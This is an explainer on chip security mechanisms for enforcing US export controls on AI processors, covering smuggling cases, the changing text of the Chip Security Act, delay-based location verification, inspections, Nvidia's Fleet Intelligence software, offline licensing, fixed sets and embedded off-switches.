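# Chip security mechanisms for keeping controlled AI chips out of non-compliant states

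## Export controls, chip smuggling and the Chip Security Act

A chip security mechanism is a feature that helps someone check or enforce the rules on a computer chip. It can be in the chip itself, in its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) or in the software around it. Some authors call it a "hardware-enabled mechanism" or "on-chip governance". The rules are mostly export controls. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI processors to China since 2022, but smugglers have still taken them there. American researchers responded by proposing to build some of the enforcement into the chips, so that a chip could prove where it is, or would no longer work fully once its permission ran out. At the start of December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips through a bill called the Chip Security Act.

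### Which chips, and who may buy them

A controlled AI chip is a data-centre processor for AI that is powerful enough to need a US export licence or an exemption from one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, lists these products mainly under two categories, 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Under the rules BIS issued in October 2023, the main test is a score equal to the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more falls under 3A090. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of that year, scores close to 16,000. An exporter who needs a licence has to name the chip's destination and the user who will have it there.

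The controls have force because so few firms can make the chips. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that the chips contain billions of transistors and require some of the world's most sophisticated factories, along with scarce, specialized memory. American companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as important to the supply chain. If those governments and the United States agreed on a security feature, every cutting-edge AI chip could have it.

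In 2022 the Biden administration began to require licences for sales of the most advanced chips to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. A month later BIS issued a rule under which it reviews applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, subject to security and supply requirements. Neither step covered Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200. This arrangement was still in place on 4 December 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

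The US has licensed large exports of AI chips to China, but few of the chips appear to have arrived. Licence records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in November 2026 show that companies sought permission to send 3.4 million chips and that BIS approved 879,868, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). The entries run from December 2025 to May 2026 and are labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July 2026 the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Smugglers therefore still have a market, especially for Blackwell chips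 and among buyers whom BIS would refuse.

### How a chip goes missing

Diversion means moving a legally exported chip to a place or user that its licence does not cover. Smuggling is the deliberate form.

Nvidia does not usually sell its processors to the companies that run them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says it normally sells chips to computer manufacturers, which combine them with other companies' components and supply the finished systems to data centres and cloud providers (Deccan Chronicle, *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips*, 2026). Nvidia therefore relies on what others report to know where its chips go after that first sale. For example, a manufacturer might sell a server to a distributor in Southeast Asia, which sells it to a reseller whose paperwork names a local data centre as the final user. The manufacturer deals with the distributor and the distributor with the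 reseller, so only the reseller knows whether the data centre ever meant to keep the server. If the server is packed up again a month after delivery, all the earlier paperwork will still look correct.

A recent criminal case suggests how smugglers might defeat inspections, the traditional remedy. In March 2026 US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server builder, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act* recounts allegations that the defendants staged dummy servers at a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. These methods could have fooled an inspector who counted servers and read labels. A newspaper arguing for the bill selected these allegations, but if they are true, the weak point was the server builder, one step away from Nvidia in the supply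 chain.

The same piece mentions a second case, announced on 25 March, in which two Americans and a Chinese national allegedly plotted to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 each, many times the usual price of one chip, so the 600 are probably servers containing several chips each.

The best-known estimate of the scale of smuggling comes from a 2025 CNAS report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, which put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. Any such figure is an inference, because nobody counts smuggled goods at the border. The top of this range is more than twenty times the bottom, so the median is useful only as an order of magnitude. The median estimate is about a sixth of the number of chips that BIS approved for China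 in the six months to May 2026.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, before the committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. These statements can both be true, because a chip can be smuggled after later resales even if Nvidia properly checked the original customer. Senators pressed Huang on how many chips had reached China this way, and *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) discusses the questions that were still open afterwards.

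Scott also cited reports in his opening statement that Chinese developers remotely use advanced American chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A chip used this way never leaves its licensed address, so it would pass any check on its location.

### The proposals

If paperwork and inspectors can both fail, the remaining option is to get evidence from the chip. The basic tool is attestation, in which a chip proves its identity and software state with a signature made using a secret key stored inside it. Dummy servers could not produce that signature, even with convincing labels. Location verification confirms that a chip is in the place or country where it is supposed to be, for instance by timing its replies to a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place.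 A usage limit goes further and restricts what the chip can do, for example by making it depend on a renewable licence.

These ideas reached policy debate through a few papers. In October 2023, CNAS published Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, when the trade had drawn little attention. In January 2024, it published *Secure, Governable Chips*, in which Onni Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers developed the hardware idea. They proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip to check that the chip has valid, current firmware and, where the rules require one, a current operating licence. They argued that much of the technology already existed. iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorised applications, and Google uses them to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

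CNAS acknowledged that commercial versions of these features do not usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to close that gap. In the meantime, it recommended starting with a firmware update for chips bound for risky destinations, then moving to designs on which tampering leaves permanent traces, and only later to chips that resist tampering outright. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, published in the same month by RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, examined two usage limits. These were offline licensing, in which the chip works fully only while it holds a signed, expiring permission, and a restriction on which other chips a chip can connect to.

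Congress has taken up the more modest half of this programme.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025 with three other Republicans and four Democrats, according to U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Tom Cotton sponsors the Senate version, and PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* lists Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, among his cosponsors.

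The bill has changed considerably since it was introduced. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 and compares it with the original. Rehman disclaims any legal training, but the quoted passages show the main changes well enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered on 28 June 2026 for the House's annual defence bill, contains a later wording.

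| | Original, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on exported chips | Location verification within 180 days | A mechanism that can reveal diversion, within one year | Same deadline, but only as far as Commerce's own recommendations go |
| Reporting to BIS | Licence holders must report diversion or tampering; rule due in 180 days | Rule due in one year must include a duty to report failed checks | Rule due in one year "may include" such a duty |
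| Study of further mechanisms | Due in one year | Due in two years | Due in two years |
| After the study | Commerce must require the mechanisms it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The longer deadlines are the most visible change. Under them, if the law were enacted in December 2026, the first checks would be due by December 2027, and enhanced mechanisms might not become compulsory until the end of 2030.

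The change in what counts as a check probably matters more. The original text required exporters to fit chips with mechanisms that verify their location. The June wording lets Commerce choose among periodic on-site audits, periodic attestations by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, timed signals to a landmark server, and any other method that gives significant confidence. ("Attestation" here means a company's statement, not a chip's cryptographic signature.) An exporter could therefore satisfy the Chip Security Act without any new technology in the chip. Dummy servers are good at defeating periodic audits. Rehman argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the people being inspected can move the evidence first.

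Both the timing and the trigger of the reporting duty have changed. The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) requires a licence holder to report when it obtains "credible information" that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user, or has been tampered with. A seller without such information has no duty to report. The committee's version instead requires a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that the chip has not been diverted. A chip that stops responding would therefore trigger a report, which makes the rule much stronger against smugglers who simply disconnect their machines. The June amendment keeps that trigger but lets Commerce decide whether to have a reporting duty at all.

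The June text covers products in categories 3A090 and 4A090, some related categories and functional equivalents, if their makers design or market them for data centres. It excludes ordinary central processors and network switches. The duty applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it does not cover chips already abroad until someone lawfully re-exports or transfers them. The text also does not direct Commerce to impose any requirement on chips inside the United States. A smuggler who buys from an American reseller could therefore get a chip without a mechanism, unless manufacturers find it simpler to put the same firmware on everything they sell.

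The amendment also allows, but does not require, Commerce to keep a register of exported chips with the location and current user of each. Rehman thinks the register should be mandatory, partly because the records could later help to verify a treaty.

The bill moved away from usage limits early. A marked-up July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) has two clauses specifying that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require, first, mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or, second, hardware-based location verification. The June 2026 text keeps both clauses but rewords the second to refer to location verification that requires physical changes to hardware. The original study was to look at ways of changing how illicitly acquired chips function, but the June version drops that item. The bill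 is now meant for finding missing chips and does nothing to make them less useful to whoever has them.

### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). The Super Micro indictment a week earlier had given the effort new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

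Supporters then sought a faster route through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By July the plan in the Senate was to add three export-control bills to it, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). These were the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more power over chip exports; and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. China's embassy in Washington objected to the measures as "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains. In November the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, spoke of a growing consensus for limits, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

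Scott first backed the bills on 3 December, the day of Huang's hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting. His was the last endorsement needed. Faisal writes that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures and that the full package could appear within days. The Chip Security Act was therefore very likely to pass, but on 4 December it was not yet law, and whether its reporting rule would say "shall" or "may" depended on the wording of that package.

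### The argument over sales

One of the chip industry's two objections to the bill is that its tracking requirements may not be feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's people told him in private, though never in writing, that they could do the tracking.

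The other objection is commercial. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, wants the defence bill kept free of such additions to avoid harming the American AI chip industry. The concern is presumably that foreign buyers who have to accept American tracking may prefer a supplier that doesn't require it, and that each lost sale would fund a competitor's next chip. Huizenga's June amendment addresses this with a waiver. Commerce must assess foreign competitors every year, and it may waive the requirements if they unduly burden US competitiveness and conflict with national security interests, and if other export powers have failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rules. To do so, it must give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

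Supporters reply that verification would increase sales. A licensing officer who has only paperwork has good reason to refuse a doubtful destination, and evidence that the chips stay where they were sent gives the officer less reason to refuse. According to the preamble of the July 2025 draft, better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible controls and "larger shipments of advanced computing hardware" to partner countries. In 2024, CNAS had proposed a firmer commitment, in which the government would promise chip companies in advance that they could access particular export markets if they built in a set of security features.

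The June text no longer contains such a promise. Commerce must include in its reports "any recommendations" for loosening controls on chips that carry the mechanisms, and it must develop incentives for adopting them, but it doesn't have to approve any additional licences. The companies would take on a definite cost for a benefit they might not get. Washington has also just opened the Chinese market to the H200 before any law required these mechanisms, which probably made the bargain less attractive to them.

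## Checking where a chip is

The most demanding check that the Chip Security Act would let Commerce choose is delay-based location verification, which times how long a chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers quickly must be close to the computer that sent the message.

### Timing a reply

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published a detailed study of the method in 2024. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne, compares several ways of locating a chip and finds this one the most promising. A check has four steps:

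1. A landmark server generates a random number, sends it to the chip and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with the secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the timer when the reply arrives, then checks that the signature came from the right chip.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The number has to be new each time so that an old answer can't be reused. The signature stops a different chip from answering. The server does the timing, so nobody has to trust the chip's clock. Most AI chips cannot run such an exchange alone, so the ordinary processor in the same machine passes the messages along. An unsigned technical outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips* and informed by interviews with seven professors, specifies that this processor should relay the chip's signed messages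 but never produce them.

The distance follows from one formula:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds about 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the figure is 150 km.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 500 km away if the signal went through fibre, and at most 750 km away however it travelled. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer through fibre and 17 even in a vacuum. The reply therefore could not have come from Shenzhen or anywhere else in mainland China.

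But the 5-millisecond reply does not prove that the chip is in Singapore. Kuala Lumpur is only about 300 km away, so a chip moved to Malaysia without permission could also pass. That would also be diversion, which BIS has reason to care about. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, rules that BIS issued in November 2026 require exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to either country.

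### Why a slow reply proves little

A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a nearby chip can also reply slowly. The time the chip spends on its signature counts as travel time, and internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In Brass and Aarne's example, data going from Moscow to New York, 7,500 km away, travels 11,050 km by way of Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. They also report that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, long enough by the formula for the reply to have come from anywhere on Earth. That was slightly longer than a round trip between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart.

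The verifier therefore sets a time limit. A chip that answers within the limit passes, and the location of any other chip remains unproved. The outline recommends measuring about 20 times in a row and using the shortest result, since congestion can only add to the physical minimum travel time. It also recommends flagging a chip only if the readings stay suspicious for hours or days.

How many honest chips would fail depends on the geography and on the signal speed the verifier assumes. Brass and Aarne work through an example with real one-way network times, which are doubled here to give round trips. A chip in Tokyo answers a landmark in Osaka in about 9.3 milliseconds. At fibre speed, this puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka, and so outside China. A chip in Shanghai takes about 48 milliseconds, which only shows that it is within 4,848 km, so it could be in China.

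The Tokyo chip passes only narrowly. If the verifier assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, to allow for radio or laser links, the same 9.3 milliseconds means the chip could be about 1,400 km away, far enough to be in Shanghai. Brass and Aarne estimate from their trials that more than half of correctly located chips might fail under this stricter assumption.

Placing landmarks closer to the chips reduces the problem. Brass and Aarne think several dozen would be enough for the whole world, because most data centres are far from China and Russia. Checking location is harder close to a border. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a landmark on that part of the coast would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign, to rule out a chip on the other side.

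Some systems try to estimate the chip's actual position from the delays to many landmarks. Researchers have achieved an accuracy of about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similar results in the United States with 450. These estimates are easier to manipulate because they treat a longer delay as a sign of greater distance, and whoever holds the chip can influence the delay. To defeat the simpler test, which only rules out China, a smuggler would have to make the reply arrive sooner than physics allows, or attack the key or the server.

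### GPS and internet addresses

A location method that is off by hundreds of kilometres can be preferable to GPS, which is accurate to within a few metres, because civilian GPS signals are easy to imitate. Brass and Aarne cite researchers who did it with about $200 of equipment. A chip would also need an antenna to use GPS, and satellite signals often can't get through data centre walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out.

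Locating a chip by its internet address requires no new hardware, but the address shows only where the connection appears to enter the network. Anyone who relays traffic through another country appears to be in that country. Relaying doesn't help against a timing check, because the detour adds delay and makes the chip look farther away.

### Silent chips, stolen keys and dishonest servers

A chip can answer a location check only while it is switched on and connected. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that the method therefore cannot detect diversion during shipping or warehousing. A deadline for each chip's first check would at least reveal that a shipment had gone missing, but perhaps months after it left. A chip that doesn't respond might also be in storage, broken or in China. A smuggled chip that never contacts a landmark works as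 well as any other, unless another mechanism disables it.

The method also assumes that only the chip can use its key. If someone extracts the key, a valid signature no longer shows where the chip is, so CNAS's warning about well-funded attackers with physical access to a chip applies here too. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by physical differences in its hardware instead of a key. They recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but an enforcement system would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips.

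The landmark servers must also be trustworthy, because a compromised server could report false times. Brass and Aarne consider landmarks inside a suspect country especially vulnerable, but a verifier who only wants to confirm that a chip is outside China doesn't need landmarks there.

Brass and Aarne expect the method to deter companies that are afraid of getting caught. They do not expect it to stop a state that does not mind getting caught, though it would make that state's smuggling more expensive. They compare it to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through.

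### Inspections, cameras and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based verification alongside five other ways of checking location that BIS could have in place within about a year.

| Method | Effectiveness | Maturity | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | Low | Relatively established | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | High | Established | Invasive |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
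| Video walkthroughs directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | High | Novel | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based verification | High | Novel | Not invasive |

"High" means that state-linked buyers, firms hiding behind shell companies and professional smuggling brokers would find a method difficult to evade. "Medium" means that a sophisticated evader has a way around it, and "low" means that even an evader with moderate resources can defeat it. Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement and ran no tests. The high ratings for inspections and timing checks look generous, because dummy servers allegedly fooled inspectors in the Super Micro case and the paper describes ways to evade a timing check.

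An inspection's rating is justified only if the inspector does more than read labels. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to confirm that the equipment runs, look for signs of tampering with the labels and check the identities of company representatives. For stronger proof, an inspector could switch on a sample of chips and have each sign a challenge. Inspectors also need to know which chips to expect. BIS has records of what exporters shipped, but most buyers do not have to keep an inventory of what is on site. Inspections are also expensive for BIS, whose requested 2027 budget of $450 million has to cover every kind of export control.

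Video is cheaper but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate a convincing live feed. The paper's main safeguard is for the auditor to make requests that staff can't predict, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a given code. Fixed cameras can also sign their footage and be placed in view of one another.

Random return requests, an idea from Fist and Grunewald's 2023 CNAS paper, would remove the need for site visits. BIS would pick serial numbers at random, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. The deadline is meant to be too short for someone to bring a chip back from another country.

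A small sample can reveal large-scale diversion. If a firm has secretly moved a tenth of its chips to China and BIS asks for 30, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If the firm has moved one chip in a hundred, the chance falls to 26%. The burden on honest owners seems modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. The burden on embassies would be greater, since they would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica. The paper suggests starting in a few countries, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

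These methods are most useful in combination because they fail in different circumstances. Avellar and Grunewald would use timing checks continuously, follow up anomalies with video, and save on-site inspections for the riskiest cases. For example, if 200 chips stop responding and the owner says they are in storage, a timing check can't verify the claim because the chips are switched off. BIS could instead ask for video of five of them within days.

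### The dispute over feasibility

Cost is not a serious obstacle to delay-based verification. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. They credit these figures to Brass and Aarne, but Brass and Aarne's 2024 study gives a lower estimate of under $1 million to set up the whole system and run it for several years. The difference may come from the size of the network. At the 2024 study's prices, $2.5 million a year would run at least 380 servers rather than several dozen. Even $12.5 million is less than a tenth of the value of the chips in the $170 million smuggling plot that prosecutors alleged in March 2026. None of these estimates includes the cost of investigating failed checks.

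The Semiconductor Industry Association objects on technical grounds, calling the tracking "untested" and "potentially infeasible". It has since described the security features as "complex, costly, and unproven", according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The claim of infeasibility is hard to defend, because Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version already works on Nvidia's H100. Google also tracks the location of its own AI chips, two sources told Reuters, but it controls the data centres they are in and so doesn't have to worry about a dishonest owner.

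Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private than its trade association was in public. Representative Foster said that Nvidia's people reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", in an account that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026 and Newsroom America summarises. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. But the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", which is consistent with Foster's account.

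The complaint that the technology is untested is fairer. A prototype can show that a chip can answer a landmark, but not how often chips in ordinary data centres would fail the check when they are where their owners say they are. The industry's trade associations want the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since validation on that scale would require the deployment that the associations oppose. Brass and Aarne's advice to begin with chips at high risk of diversion would help resolve this, because the first deployments would provide the missing error rates.

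### Nvidia's own tool

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. When Nvidia introduced the software in December 2025, it was optional and customers installed it themselves. Tom's Hardware noted that this limited its value against smugglers. Nvidia had earlier declined to tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Huang now told the Senate that it would help, but that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

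Fleet Intelligence is mainly a maintenance tool. A program on each server sends data about the chips' power use, temperature, performance and configuration to Nvidia's cloud service, and the customer sees the results on a dashboard. It estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It can also check cryptographically that a chip is genuine and unaltered, but only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, as daily.dev reports. It can monitor the H100 and H200, which belong to the older Hopper generation, but its evidence about them is weaker because it can't run this check.

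Some sellers may welcome the requirement. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American firm with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly promise to install the tool if that helped customers get approved for chips. Supporters of the Chip Security Act have this bargain in mind, although so far no licence depends on installing the tool.

The software covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than CNAS's median estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024 alone. The new requirement doesn't apply to US-based cloud companies, to foreign businesses, universities and governments that run chips for their own use, or to AMD's chips. The software also can't detect a Chinese user who rents a chip in a permitted country. Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers' sites to check that the hardware is still there, but people who already have smuggled chips aren't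 its customers and have no reason to install the software.

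## Limiting what a chip can do

A smuggled chip keeps working no matter how many location checks it fails. A usage limit is meant to make that chip worth less, since few people would pay a smuggler's premium for a chip that will stop working within a month. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, presents such limits as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not as a replacement for export controls.

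### Offline licensing

A few months after RAND and CNAS proposed offline licensing, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) described the simplest version that might run on existing chips. Each licence is a small file containing one chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. A regulator signs the file with a private key. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

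The chip checks for a licence when it starts up and whenever its allowance of cycles runs out. It accepts a licence only if the file names that chip, the licence number is higher than any it has used before, the allowance makes sense, and the signature matches the regulator's public key in the firmware. It then records the number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and counts down the cycles as it runs.

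A chip with Petrie's firmware does not compute without a valid licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 hardware mechanisms, reports that RAND's version would instead slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, 10,000 smuggled chips would do the work of 100 unrestricted ones.

The owner doesn't need to connect the chips to the internet. Petrie suggests that the owner of an isolated data centre could email the chips' IDs to the regulator and load the licences it sends back.

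The length of the licence determines how much work a smuggler can get out of a chip. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and has just received a 30-day licence. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the chip can perform at most 2.6 × 10²¹ more operations, and 10,000 such chips can perform 2.6 × 10²⁵. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. A smuggler with 10,000 chips could therefore, at full speed, train a model above that threshold before the licences ran out. Shorter licences would prevent this, but honest owners would have to renew them more often:

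| Licence length | Most operations by one chip | Most operations by 10,000 chips | Licences a year for 10,000 honestly used chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | about 120,000 |
| 7 days | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | about 520,000 |
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ | 8.6 × 10²³ | about 3,650,000 |

Software could handle most of these renewals. The greater burden is the risk of interruption. If licences lasted one day, a weekend-long fault at the regulator would stop every honest owner's chips.

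Memory may also limit how short licences can be. The safest place to record used licences is a set of fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, and Petrie thinks a current chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses one fuse, a chip that lasts five years needs about 60 fuses for monthly licences, 260 for weekly ones and 1,800 for daily ones. To avoid using fuses, the chip could send the regulator a new random number each time it starts and wait for a signed reply.

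These figures are limits on what a chip can do after its last licence, which may be issued long after the chip is diverted. The licence doesn't record where the chip is. A front company in Malaysia could keep requesting licences for chips already in Shenzhen and forward the licences there. The regulator could refuse only after it discovered the diversion. For this reason, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) recommends combining licensing with verification, such as a location check. If the regulator renewed a licence only after the chip passed a timing check, the scheme would fail at the next renewal.

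A smuggler could also save up licences before moving the chips. Petrie proposes that the regulator demand signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

Someone with the chip in hand could attack its firmware. The chip checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware at startup, and disturbing its power supply at exactly the right moment can make it accept a false signature. Petrie expects such attacks to be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That is plausible for a smuggling ring, but less so for a government with its own laboratories.

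### Fixed sets

RAND's other proposal, the "fixed set", would limit how many chips can work together. The exporter would approve a group of chips, often called a pod, that may exchange data at full speed. Before opening a fast connection, a chip would have to check that the chip at the other end belongs to its pod. If it doesn't, the connection would be slow. Ansari mentions a proposed limit of 1 gigabyte a second outside the pod, from a BIS request for comment. A modern data-centre network card can handle about 100 gigabytes a second.

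This matters for training because thousands of chips work on the same model and must repeatedly combine their results. Suppose each training step takes two seconds of computation, after which every chip has to exchange 10 gigabytes with chips outside its pod. At 100 gigabytes a second, the exchange takes a tenth of a second. At 1 gigabyte a second, it takes ten seconds, so the chips spend five-sixths of their time waiting.

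Running a finished model requires much less communication between pods. If the model fits in one pod, each pod can have its own copy and answer different users. With pods of eight, 10,000 smuggled chips could run 1,250 copies that never need to exchange data. The traffic to and from users is mostly text, for which 1 gigabyte a second is plenty. A fixed set would therefore do little to stop a buyer who wanted to run an existing model for surveillance or cyberattacks. Ansari also notes that developers can improve a model's abilities by giving it more computation while it runs, which makes limits on training alone less useful.

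Even for training, the limit may not remain effective. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. These models are small by current standards, but the methods are improving. Ansari found no published analysis of what speed limit would prevent the training of leading models while still allowing legitimate scientific computing. CNAS, which calls the idea "bandwidth bottlenecking", wants exporters to be able to change the limit after sale. This would help the limit keep up with new training methods, but buyers would have to trust whoever can change it.

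The fixed set may be most useful for sales to buyers the US government partly trusts. CNAS suggests it could spare countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates from a blanket ban.

### Off-switches throughout the chip

A firmware licence relies on a few checks, and an attacker who gets past them can use the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of separate checks into the silicon. Each check, called a "security block", controls a small but essential operation, such as adding numbers or directing data to the right part of the chip.

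When the chip switches on, each block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority returns a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the licence's signature, adds to its allowance and then counts down as it works. If the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip's results become useless.

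To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Specialists can edit a circuit with a beam of ions, but at 10,000 blocks per chip, unlocking 10,000 chips would take more than 50 million precise edits. The blocks need only the authority's public key, so they contain no secret to steal. Each block uses fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy about 0.5% of an H100.

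This design would also make it harder to save up licences. A smuggler normally has to unplug a chip to move it. When the chip restarts, its allowances reset to zero and it generates new random numbers, so old licences no longer work. The smuggler would then need new licences from the authority, probably obtained through a front company.

A flaw shared by every block would still be a serious weakness. Petrie therefore recommends putting several independently designed types of block on each chip, including some that don't depend on cryptography. None of this would help if someone stole the authority's signing key.

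### Guarantee processors

A security block can only allow or refuse work. "Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEG, would let a chip enforce more detailed rules, such as a cap on the number of operations in one training run. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a study of the design, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025).

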